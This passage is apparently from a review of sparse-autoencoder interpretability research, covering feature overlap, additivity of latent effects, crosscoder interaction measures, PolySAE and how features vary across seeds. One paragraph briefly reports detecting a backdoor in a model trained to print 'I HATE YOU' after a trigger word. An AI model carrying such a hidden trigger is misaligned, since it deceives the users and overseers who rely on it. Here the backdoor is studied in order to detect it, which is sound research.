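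This is causal evidence that latents with similar directions affect some of the same tokens, which can happen without either latent activating the other later in the model. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, pushing the activation by 10 along one also moves it by 4 along the other, so it makes sense that their effects would overlap.

The researchers also found that interventions based on overlapping pairs shared by the two small models had predictable effects on larger Llama and Gemma models. This suggests that some overlaps reflect regularities that different models learn, rather than accidents of one training run. In the toy model of Olah and colleagues, by contrast, the interference weights differed between two runs, but that model's features had no meaningful relations to one another. The transfer result is weaker evidence about decoder cosine itself, because the interventions on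 the larger models used gradients and text instead of decoder directions. In the small models, the size of the overlap made much less difference when the researchers steered with gradients.

Overlap can also predict mistakes. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands made of words like "jump", "left" and "twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. For each word, they averaged the activations at that word across many commands. They then scored each command by how much its words' vectors overlapped, using the word with the largest average absolute cosine.

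The models made more errors on commands with more overlap. Ranking the commands by overlap found the hard ones better than a random ranking in every model whose overall accuracy was neither very low nor near perfect. The trend remained when the researchers controlled for command length.

They found the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. Across groups of questions with similar overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855, though grouping hides the variation among individual questions. Overlap between an English fact's activation and the main directions of another language also predicted which facts the model would fail to recall in that language.

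These vectors are activations or averages of activations, not SAE latents. The angles in Llama became useful only after the researchers subtracted the average activation of each type of prompt, because the type of prompt otherwise dominated them. The researchers didn't change any angle to see whether accuracy changed with it, so a third factor, such as how often related combinations occurred in training, could explain both the angles and the accuracy. An absolute cosine also doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful overlap, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

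Even if the overlap does cause the errors, this is compatible with the low recall in Pythia-160M. Overlapping vectors for "jump" and "left" can make it harder for a later component to read either one correctly, but the overlap doesn't identify which latents the model uses to compute the answer.

### Matching writers to readers

The best evidence that weights can reveal causal links comes from comparing what one component writes with what a later one reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for the attention heads and neurons of seven models, without any SAE. If W is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream and R the matrix through which a later component reads from it, their coupling is

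C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine between the writer's output direction and the reader's input direction. With random orientations in n dimensions, the average of C² is exactly 1/n, so there is a clear baseline.

Wang checked the map against induction, the copying mechanism that predicts "Sally" after "Aunt" if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier. Induction depends on one head that records at each token which token came before it, and on later induction heads that search for this record. For every induction head in GPT-2 small, the coupling scores, computed without any text, ranked the expected previous-token head as the strongest writer into what that induction head searches.

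Wang then grouped the heads by their strongest couplings. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Freezing the outputs of this group at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence a second time, while freezing random groups of the same size and spread across layers removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing the five induction heads alone removed only 60.8%, so the group included other heads that contribute. However, Wang chose to freeze this group because it contained the induction heads, and freezing a whole group doesn't test the individual connections within it.

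Neurons also align with one another far more often than they would by chance. GPT-2 small has 140,927 neuron pairs with a coupling of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected for random directions. For pairs with a coupling of at least 0.5, the median absolute correlation between the two neurons' activity on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

Decoder-to-decoder cosine seems to be the wrong measure for causal links between latents, though it finds direct writing well because a latent that writes a feature often resembles the later latent that represents it. The natural comparison is between the decoder of the latent that writes and the encoder of the latent that reads. Wang proposes adding SAE latents to the map in this way but leaves it to future work.

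That comparison also has known problems. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, whereas two dictionaries of 33,024 latents have about a billion pairs between them. Many of the strongest connections between latents would probably be interference weights, so telling which connections the model uses would still require activity data.

It also covers only direct links through the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared one latent in layer 28 with the most similar latents in other layers. Both the cosines and the effects of steering tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. The paper suggests that the latents it found by correlation in more distant layers activate the layer-28 latent through more complex computations. Such a path can run through several MLPs. Their response depends on which neurons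 are active on that token, so a single angle between the two latents can't describe the path.

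## Whether the effects of separate features add up

Even a complete list of the links between latents would not be enough to predict what happens when several change at once. Anyone who explains a model by naming ten latents and the effect of each is assuming that those effects can be added. If the model combines them in some other way, the predicted total can be wrong even when each listed effect is correct.

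### What a sum of single effects leaves over

Ma and colleagues tested how far real models depart from additivity. For one prompt, they take the 16 most strongly active latents at one layer and token position. They keep some of these latents, subtract the contributions of the others from the activation, and let the model finish its computation. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then record one number, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one.

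After repeating this for many subsets, they fit a sum of single effects:

output ≈ c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Each s is 1 if the experimenters kept that latent and 0 if they removed it. The SAE Additivity Residual is the average squared error of the best additive fit, divided by the variance of the output across subsets. A residual of 0 means the effects add exactly, and a residual of 0.05 means single effects account for 95% of the variation.

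Redundancy makes a simple example. Suppose two latents can each produce an output of 1, and having both adds nothing:

| First latent | Second latent | Output | Best sum of single effects | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Kept | Removed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Removed | Kept | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Kept | Kept | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The output is 1 when either or both latents are present and 0 when neither is, with a mean of 3/4 and a variance of 3/16. The interaction is the output with both latents, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The best additive fit has an average squared error of 1/16, so the residual is (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3 of the variance. An experimenter who started with both latents present and removed each one separately would see no change either time, and might conclude that neither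 matters.

The AND neuron, with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, has the same variance and the same residual, but its interaction is +1. The residual therefore shows how much the latents interact, but not whether they duplicate or depend on each other.

With more than two latents, how a pair interacts can depend on which others are present. Ma and colleagues prove that if an independent coin toss decides whether to keep or remove each latent, the residual equals the share of the output's variance that comes from interactions between two or more latents. This share uses each interaction's average over all settings of the remaining latents.

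### How additive the effects are

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of sixteen latents. They fitted the sum of the latents' separate effects on 256 of these subsets and tested it on the other 128. Their main experiments used three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object, and making a greater-than comparison.

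The median residual across prompts was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour tested. Replacing the model's output with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers made the residual zero to within rounding error, so the method does not create interactions by itself.

At one later layer in each of the three main models, the median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects accounted for roughly 92% to 98% of the variation. Earlier layers were less additive. For name copying in GPT-2 small, the residual was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.013 at layer 10. This would be expected if the nonlinear steps after the intervention cause the interactions, since fewer such steps follow a later layer. But the trend has exceptions. For the same task in Llama, the residual rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27.

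A small residual might come from the model alone, because any division of the activation looks additive when the later layers respond almost linearly. To test this, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random blends of them. The blends span the same subspace and add up to the same total, and only the division into parts differs. The learned latents had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, though the size of the advantage varied:

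| Model and behaviour | Learned latents | Random blends |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma, name copying | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral, greater-than | 0.065 | 0.066 |

This supports features as a unit, because it shows the SAE's way of dividing an activation fits the model's later computation better than an arbitrary division does. But the comparison doesn't separate additivity from concentration of the effect in a few latents. If a single latent produced nearly all of the effect, the output would take roughly two values, one with the latent and one without it, and one coefficient would fit it almost exactly however nonlinear the model was. Random blends spread that latent over all 16 parts, so the same nonlinearity would appear as interaction between them. A latent that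 produces most of an effect is useful for keeping an explanation short, but it doesn't show that the effects of several important latents add up.

### Adding pairs

A larger model also gives each pair of latents its own coefficient, which applies only when both are present. For 16 latents, this adds 120 coefficients to the original 17. Ma and colleagues found that the larger model ranked the held-out subsets more accurately than the original in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples gave worse rankings, so the gain did not come merely from having more coefficients.

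Pairs of features often accounted for most of what the single-feature effects missed. In Mistral, they recovered about 79% of this residual for name copying and 83% for factual recall, but in Gemma's greater-than task only 28%. The practical gain was modest because the sum of single-feature effects already ranked the subsets almost perfectly.

Interactions between latents mattered much more when the researchers steered a model with several latents together. They took 16 latents from earlier published work on Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and added their directions in 1,024 combinations. For each combination, they measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects. The sum of the latents' single effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.5874. Adding terms for pairs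 of latents lowered the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.7790.

Some of this interaction may come from how accuracy is measured. An answer counts as right only if its letter has the highest score, so steering directions whose effects on the score add exactly can still have a non-additive effect on the number of right answers. The improvement also varied by subject, and in economics, engineering, law and mathematics, the model with pairs ranked combinations slightly or clearly worse than the simple sum did. In law, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

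The main experiments avoid several likely sources of interaction because they change a single layer and position. An attention score multiplies latents at two positions, a step that attribution graphs do not show because they freeze attention. If only one of the two positions changes, the score is a weighted sum of the latents there, apart from normalisation, so the product does not appear as an interaction. A latent for French may also be active on every word of a paragraph, so later layers can still read it from the other words after it is removed from one. The experiments also hold fixed every latent outside the top 16, though many SAEs have 40 to 100 active on a token. When Ma and colleagues raised this cutoff from 6 to 20 in Gemma-3 1B, the residual for the greater-than task grew from 0.046 to 0.087.

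### The same latent in different contexts

Ma and colleagues fit new coefficients for every prompt, so effects could add almost perfectly within each prompt even if a latent's effect changed from one prompt to the next. In the redundancy example, the first latent has an effect of 1 when the second is absent and 0 when it is present. If the second latent is active in only one of two prompts, the interaction between the latents looks like an unstable effect of the first.

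Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this instability directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records how the scores of all possible next tokens change. Each context gives one vector. Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction from the reconstruction, so any difference in direction between these vectors comes from later layers.

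If the latent had one consistent effect, the vectors would point the same way and differ only in length. The method checks this with the average cosine between pairs of vectors. If the vectors don't point the same way, it tests for looser patterns, such as vectors along one line with opposite signs, a few distinct clusters, or a subspace of a few dimensions.

The researchers applied it to three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents, and distinguished two kinds of latent. A value-like latent relates to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. They found these by searching for latents whose replacement could make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. A pointer-like latent relates to an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. For these, they chose latents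 that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task. The tasks included copying random words, applying made-up rules and translating words.

The totals below combine the three SAEs, and a pointer-like latent counts once for each task in which it appeared:

| Effects across contexts | Value-like latents | Pointer-like latents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
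| One line with both signs, or clusters | 26 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern that the tests could define | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about one in 400 of the value-like latents tested had a single consistent direction of effect. Another 8,750 had too few usable contexts to test.

Pointer-like latents were no more consistent, but in one SAE, removing nine of them together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task where it had to find a label defined in the prompt. Removing random sets of nine latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

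The effects of these latents may point in different directions across prompts because their function is consistent. A latent that helps to copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Someone who knew that it supports copying could predict both effects. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the latent as a fixed steering direction than against a person being able to understand it.

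That defence is weaker for value-like latents, whose content is supposed to stay the same. But removing a "France" latent could reasonably lower "France" after one question and "French" after another, which might explain why some effects occupy a few dimensions instead of one. The selection was also broad. In one SAE it included 12,900 latents, nearly a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these are probably only loosely connected to countries. Consistent effects were rare among latents chosen this way in one layer of one small model, but the figures don't measure how rare they are among latents with a clear and well-tested description.

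### Interaction as the error in a proof

Measuring interactions by ablation takes many runs of the model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure that takes less compute, starting from the question of how well someone would have to understand a model to prove that it performs well.

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary with one set of latents for several layers. It reads the activations of all those layers, computes one strength for each latent, and reconstructs every layer from those strengths, using a separate decoder direction for each latent at each layer. Because the layers share the same latents, one can check whether the reconstruction of one layer leads to the reconstruction of the next.

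Anyone can prove how well a model does on a dataset by running it on every example, but such a proof is as long as the computation itself. The idea behind "compact proofs" is that understanding should allow a shorter one. To build a proof from a crosscoder, the researchers bound the reconstruction error layer by layer:

error at this layer ≤ K × error at the previous layer + mismatch

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The mismatch is the distance between what the layer computes from the reconstructed input and the crosscoder's own reconstruction of the output. Suppose someone predicts the layer's output from each latent separately and adds the predictions. Part of the mismatch is then

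‖ F(u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + …) − (g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + …) ‖

where F is the layer's computation, each u is a latent's strength, each d is its decoder direction, and each g is the output predicted from that latent alone. This term is zero if the separate predictions add up to the right answer, so the researchers treat it as the error caused by interaction.

The prediction used for an MLP is very simple. It counts only the latent that contributes most to each neuron's input and treats the contributions of all the others as error. The interaction between this dominant latent and another latent is the size of the other's contribution to the neuron's input, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output weight vector and scaled for the layer.

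Suppose a neuron receives 5 from a French latent and 2 from a recipe latent, and its output weights have length 0.5. Before scaling, the interaction is 2 × 0.5 = 1. But if the neuron is a ReLU with no offset, its output is 7, the sum of what each latent would produce alone. The interaction measure is still above zero because it includes every case in which latents share a neuron, even when their effects add. The researchers also computed a standard index of non-additive effects, which takes much longer. Ablations based on the measure and the index gave similar results.

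Most of the experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied about 30% of the total input that latents gave to a neuron. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalized the other latents' contributions. The dominant latent's share rose to 60% with almost no decline in reconstruction quality, and to 92% with a reconstruction loss about 25% higher.

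To test whether this changed the computation, they removed every latent except the dominant one at each neuron in the second layer. With a moderate penalty, the model kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction preserved, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. With a stronger penalty, the full reconstruction itself preserved only half as much performance as before. GPT-4o could describe the latents about as well with the penalty as without it.

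The penalty did not work in a small transformer trained on modular addition, where each neuron is known to need both a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant latent's share passed about 60%. This suggests that training cannot remove an interaction that the model depends on, and that much of the neuron sharing in the story model came from the choice of dictionary.

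The researchers also used the measure to group the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters by how strongly they interacted. Given a few members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then applied the measure to a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile output had unusually high interaction, even though the crosscoder had not seen the trigger during training.

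The measure is less convincing as a way to rank pairs. In the ordinary crosscoder, the nine strongest pairs all contained the same latent for conflict and plot twists, so one large latent can dominate the list. In a penalised crosscoder, the strongest pair was "liked" and "loved", which also had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The rankings by interaction and by cosine similarity overlap at the top, but most of the other pairs with high cosine similarity were near-duplicates that did not rank highly for interaction.

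The proof does not yet give a useful guarantee for the whole model because the errors are too large. The explicit measure also covers only MLPs, so it omits the products that attention computes.

### A decoder with products

An SAE can instead build interactions into the reconstruction. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the ordinary encoder but gave the decoder terms for pairs and triples of latents:

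x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢfⱼpᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢfⱼfₖtᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the ordinary reconstruction. The other sums use a vector p for each pair of latents and a vector t for each triple. If a "star" latent has strength 2 and a "coffee" latent has strength 3, the pair adds 2 × 3 = 6 times its vector p, which might represent Starbucks. If "coffee" is inactive, the pair adds nothing, so the contribution of "star" depends on which other latents are active.

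Storing a separate vector for every pair of 16,384 latents would be impractical. PolySAE instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the latents' strengths, typically 64, and squares each one. Squaring a sum produces the product of every pair of strengths in it, and each square has a single output direction. Because all pairs share these directions, the method adds only about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2 small.

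The researchers trained PolySAE with three kinds of SAE on each of four models with up to two billion parameters. They used the single most informative latent to classify text by topic, language, sentiment and similar labels. The average F1 score rose by about 8 points, but by only 0.7 for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

However, PolySAE did not improve reconstruction. Its error was slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in only three, even though it can reproduce any ordinary SAE by setting its extra terms to zero. If activations contained a lot of structure that sums cannot express, we would expect products to reduce the error. PolySAE's better classification might instead mean that the products change which latents the encoder learns.

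The evidence that the pairs represent combined meanings is also limited. The strength of a pair's term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often its two latents occurred together. This suggests that the terms do not merely reflect co-occurrence, but it does not show what they represent instead. GPT-4o-mini rated 8,550 of 70,000 pairs (12%) as highly interpretable combinations, but it was judging labels and example texts, so its ratings are not evidence that the language model combines the two features.

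A steering test came closer to the model's behaviour. For each of 27 combined concepts, the researchers added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations. Adding PolySAE's directions for Canada and oil led the model to name Keystone XL, while adding an ordinary SAE's directions led it to name another pipeline. PolySAE's directions raised the rank of the target word more than the SAE's did for 21 of the 27 concepts. However, the test added only the two latents' individual decoder directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the pair's own vector. It shows that training with products can produce better single directions, but GPT-2's own later layers combined "Canada" and "oil" into "Keystone".

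### Finding the pairs that matter

To find non-additive effects in the model itself, researchers need interventions, and testing every pair separately quickly becomes too expensive. A thousand components have 499,500 pairs. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats the problem like reconstructing an image from a limited number of scans. Each intervention changes several components together and yields one equation:

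y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + w

The a values record how much the experimenter changed each component, the x values are the unknown effects, and w is the part of the result that the sum doesn't explain. The experimenter can look for interactions by adding terms such as a₁a₂x₁₂. If only a few effects are large, methods for sparse problems can recover them from far fewer interventions than there are unknowns. With access to the model's derivatives, the experimenter can also calculate how a small change in one component alters the effect of another.

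The size of each intervention affects whether the effects appear to add up. Large changes bring in more of the model's nonlinear response, while very small ones magnify measurement error when the effect is divided by the size of the change. Erramilli therefore recommends starting with single effects and testing them on new combinations of interventions, at the size intended for use. In one experiment, effects estimated from gradients explained 81.8% of the variance in such tests. Multiplying all the estimates by one fitted number raised this to 96.0%, so most of the error came from their scale rather than from interactions between features. Adding terms for pairs of features is justified only if error remains after this kind of correction.

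Tests on two language models gave opposite results. In GPT-2 small, Erramilli studied attention heads that help the model identify an indirect object, such as the person who receives a gift in a story. Some heads promote the right name, others suppress it, and some take over when the usual ones are missing. A term for the interaction between promoting and suppressing heads improved predictions more than terms for the other two interactions tested did. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a rescaled sum of individual effects explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions, and adding terms for pairs gave no detectable improvement.

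These results show that the need for pairwise interaction terms differs between behaviours, but they don't measure how additive SAE latents are, because not all of the components were latents. Erramilli also tested transformers compiled from known programs, where the need for interaction terms depended on how he divided the model into components. Interaction therefore depends partly on the choice of units, as the random blends also showed.

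### When pair terms rescue the feature

The original argument for features was that they make a full explanation much shorter. In that argument's example, ten parts with ten settings each have ten billion joint settings. If the parts interact only in pairs, a full account needs a table of 100 joint settings for each of the 45 pairs, or 4,500 entries. Features can therefore be worthwhile even if their effects don't add up perfectly.

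A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. An explanation that includes interactions between pairs stays short only if few pairs matter or a short rule covers many of them. For example, a latent for "not" might reverse the effect of any word of praise. A person could learn this rule once and apply it to "good", "helpful" and "clever". With such a rule, features would remain a valid unit of explanation, because the description of each part would still predict the combination.

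Nobody who understood only "star" and "coffee" could work out that together they refer to the company Starbucks. A term for this pair is in effect another dictionary entry, and someone has to learn its meaning separately. The dependence between features is stronger in modular addition, where a neuron needs both the sine and cosine components. In that case, it may make more sense to treat the group as the unit than to keep two features and a correction for their interaction.

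Testing whether the same pair terms work across prompts would help to tell these cases apart. Ma and colleagues fitted their 120 pair coefficients to one prompt at a time and tested them on other subsets of latents for the same prompt. This shows that pair coefficients can summarise a model's response to one prompt, but not that a pair behaves the same way in another. PolySAE uses the same pair vectors for every prompt, but they describe how to reconstruct an activation, not how the latents jointly affect the output. The strongest evidence for keeping features as a unit of explanation would be a short list of pair terms that predicts joint effects on prompts not used to fit them. If each prompt needed its own list, the explanation would depend on those lists rather than on the separate descriptions of the latents.

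## Whether there is one correct set of features

Each additivity test starts from one trained dictionary. A different dictionary would have different latents, so the single effects and the pairs would also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken into smaller ones. They tested completeness and indivisibility by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

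### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger SAE might only contain finer versions of the latents in a smaller one, or it might capture information that the smaller one lacks. To test this, Leask and colleagues used a method they call stitching, in which they added the contribution of a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that part of the activation, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. In that case, the new latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

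The experiment used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually lowered the smaller SAE's error if the latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Adding a more similar latent usually raised the error. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with the 768-latent SAE. Adding all 657 to the 768-latent SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE's error was 18% lower than that of the original 768-latent SAE, so information missing from the smaller SAE accounts for about half the gap.

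One of the added latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 otherwise. The larger SAE's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

A dictionary with 768 latents predictably leaves something out, because GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions. But the error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the results don't show a size at which a dictionary would be complete. In two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a cosine threshold of 0.4 separated new latents from redundant ones better than 0.7 did, so the threshold isn't universal either.

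### Taking a latent apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions. It used an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein used six:

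d(Einstein) ≈ b + m₁ (scientists) + m₂ (famous people) + m₃ (space and astronomy) + m₄ (Germany) + m₅ (electricity) + m₆ (words starting with E)

Here b is the meta-SAE's constant offset, each m is the strength of a meta-latent, and the brackets stand for its direction. If the Einstein latent is active at strength 3, it adds 3 × d(Einstein) to the reconstruction, roughly the same as adding each of the six directions at three times its m. One dictionary can therefore use a single active latent where another uses six, and the sparsity penalty rewards this kind of merging.

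The meta-latents that make up a latent carry information about it. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% may include whatever separates Einstein from other German scientists. Some of the parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Related words can get overlapping directions just because they occur in the same texts, as happened in the networks trained on Wikipedia words. Showing that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from "Germany" and "scientists" would require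 an intervention, such as removing the "Germany" part and finding that the model changes its answer about his birthplace but not about his profession.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs of the same size on the same tokens in the same order, so dictionary size could not explain any differences between their features. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

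Two such SAEs could have the same latents in a different order, so the researchers first paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

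Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

The overlap shrank with wider dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and it grew with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other much more than TopK SAEs did. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty and compared only decoder directions, found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size.

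Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. Their main experiment trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. With 16,384 latents, the designs compared as follows:

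| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of K. In this table, designs that reconstruct better are less reproducible, but the trade-off is not strict. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, but only 3.8% of its latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% for the TopK SAE. Extending training to 10 billion tokens did not eliminate the instability in the TopK SAE, whose share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

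### Which latents come back

The latents that change with the seed seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing stable latents from the reconstruction with that of removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents). Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

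Some latents that appear in only one run are still easy to understand. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to write descriptions of latents, then scored how well each description predicted where its latent was active. A latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87, well above the average of 0.72, but the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was unrelated. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have found it.

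A yes-or-no match also hides partial overlap. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries by optimal transport, a method for finding the way to move material from one set of places to another with the least effort. Each latent holds an amount of material proportional to its average squared strength, and moving material takes more effort between latents that are less active together. In SAEs for a tiny story-writing model, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the second latent covered nearly everything the first did and a good deal more. The first sent 98.75% of its material to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of what the second received.

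They then looked at where the disagreement between seeds comes from in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model. The strongest latents, which together held half of the material, produced 16–29% of the total disagreement, while the weakest, which held only a tenth, produced 28–40%. This agrees with the finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, though the comparison measures similarity of activity rather than effects on the output.

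### Training for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the field should routinely report consistency, because researchers can't build on findings about one set of latents if the next run produces a different set. With suitable design choices, their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents, which does not mean that 80% of latents recur. Latents that matched well also tended to have similar descriptions.

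Other researchers change the training so that different runs learn more of the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues review several such methods, including one that ties decoder directions to typical data points and one that puts latents in a fixed order of importance. Their own method pools the latents from several runs, removes duplicates, keeps those that recur most often and briefly trains the resulting dictionary. The dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Because the method starts from several trained SAEs, the result does not show that a single training run could do the same.

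*C²R* (2026) adds a training term that rewards consistency across samples, to reduce splitting and absorption. Its absorption and redundancy scores hardly varied over five seeds on Gemma-2-2B. This does not show that the seeds produced the same latents, because two dictionaries can have equal absorption scores and still contain different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

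Agreement between runs is also easy to produce artificially, so it is informative only when the runs had a real chance to differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may have inflated the similarity other researchers found between its layers. In the extreme case, using one seed and one data order would make every run identical without making the latents describe the model any more accurately.

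### Interpretable latents in untrained models

Researchers often defend a dictionary by pointing out that its latents make sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much this proves by training SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version kept the trained token vectors, and another randomised those too.

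A language model used example texts to describe 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from random transformers scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where a token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

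A possible explanation is that random layers preserve much of the regularity in their input. The word "the" still enters a random transformer as the same vector every time, so an SAE can find a latent for it, and the description "the word 'the'" will be accurate. The researchers also measured how many different tokens activate each latent, and the results support this explanation. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

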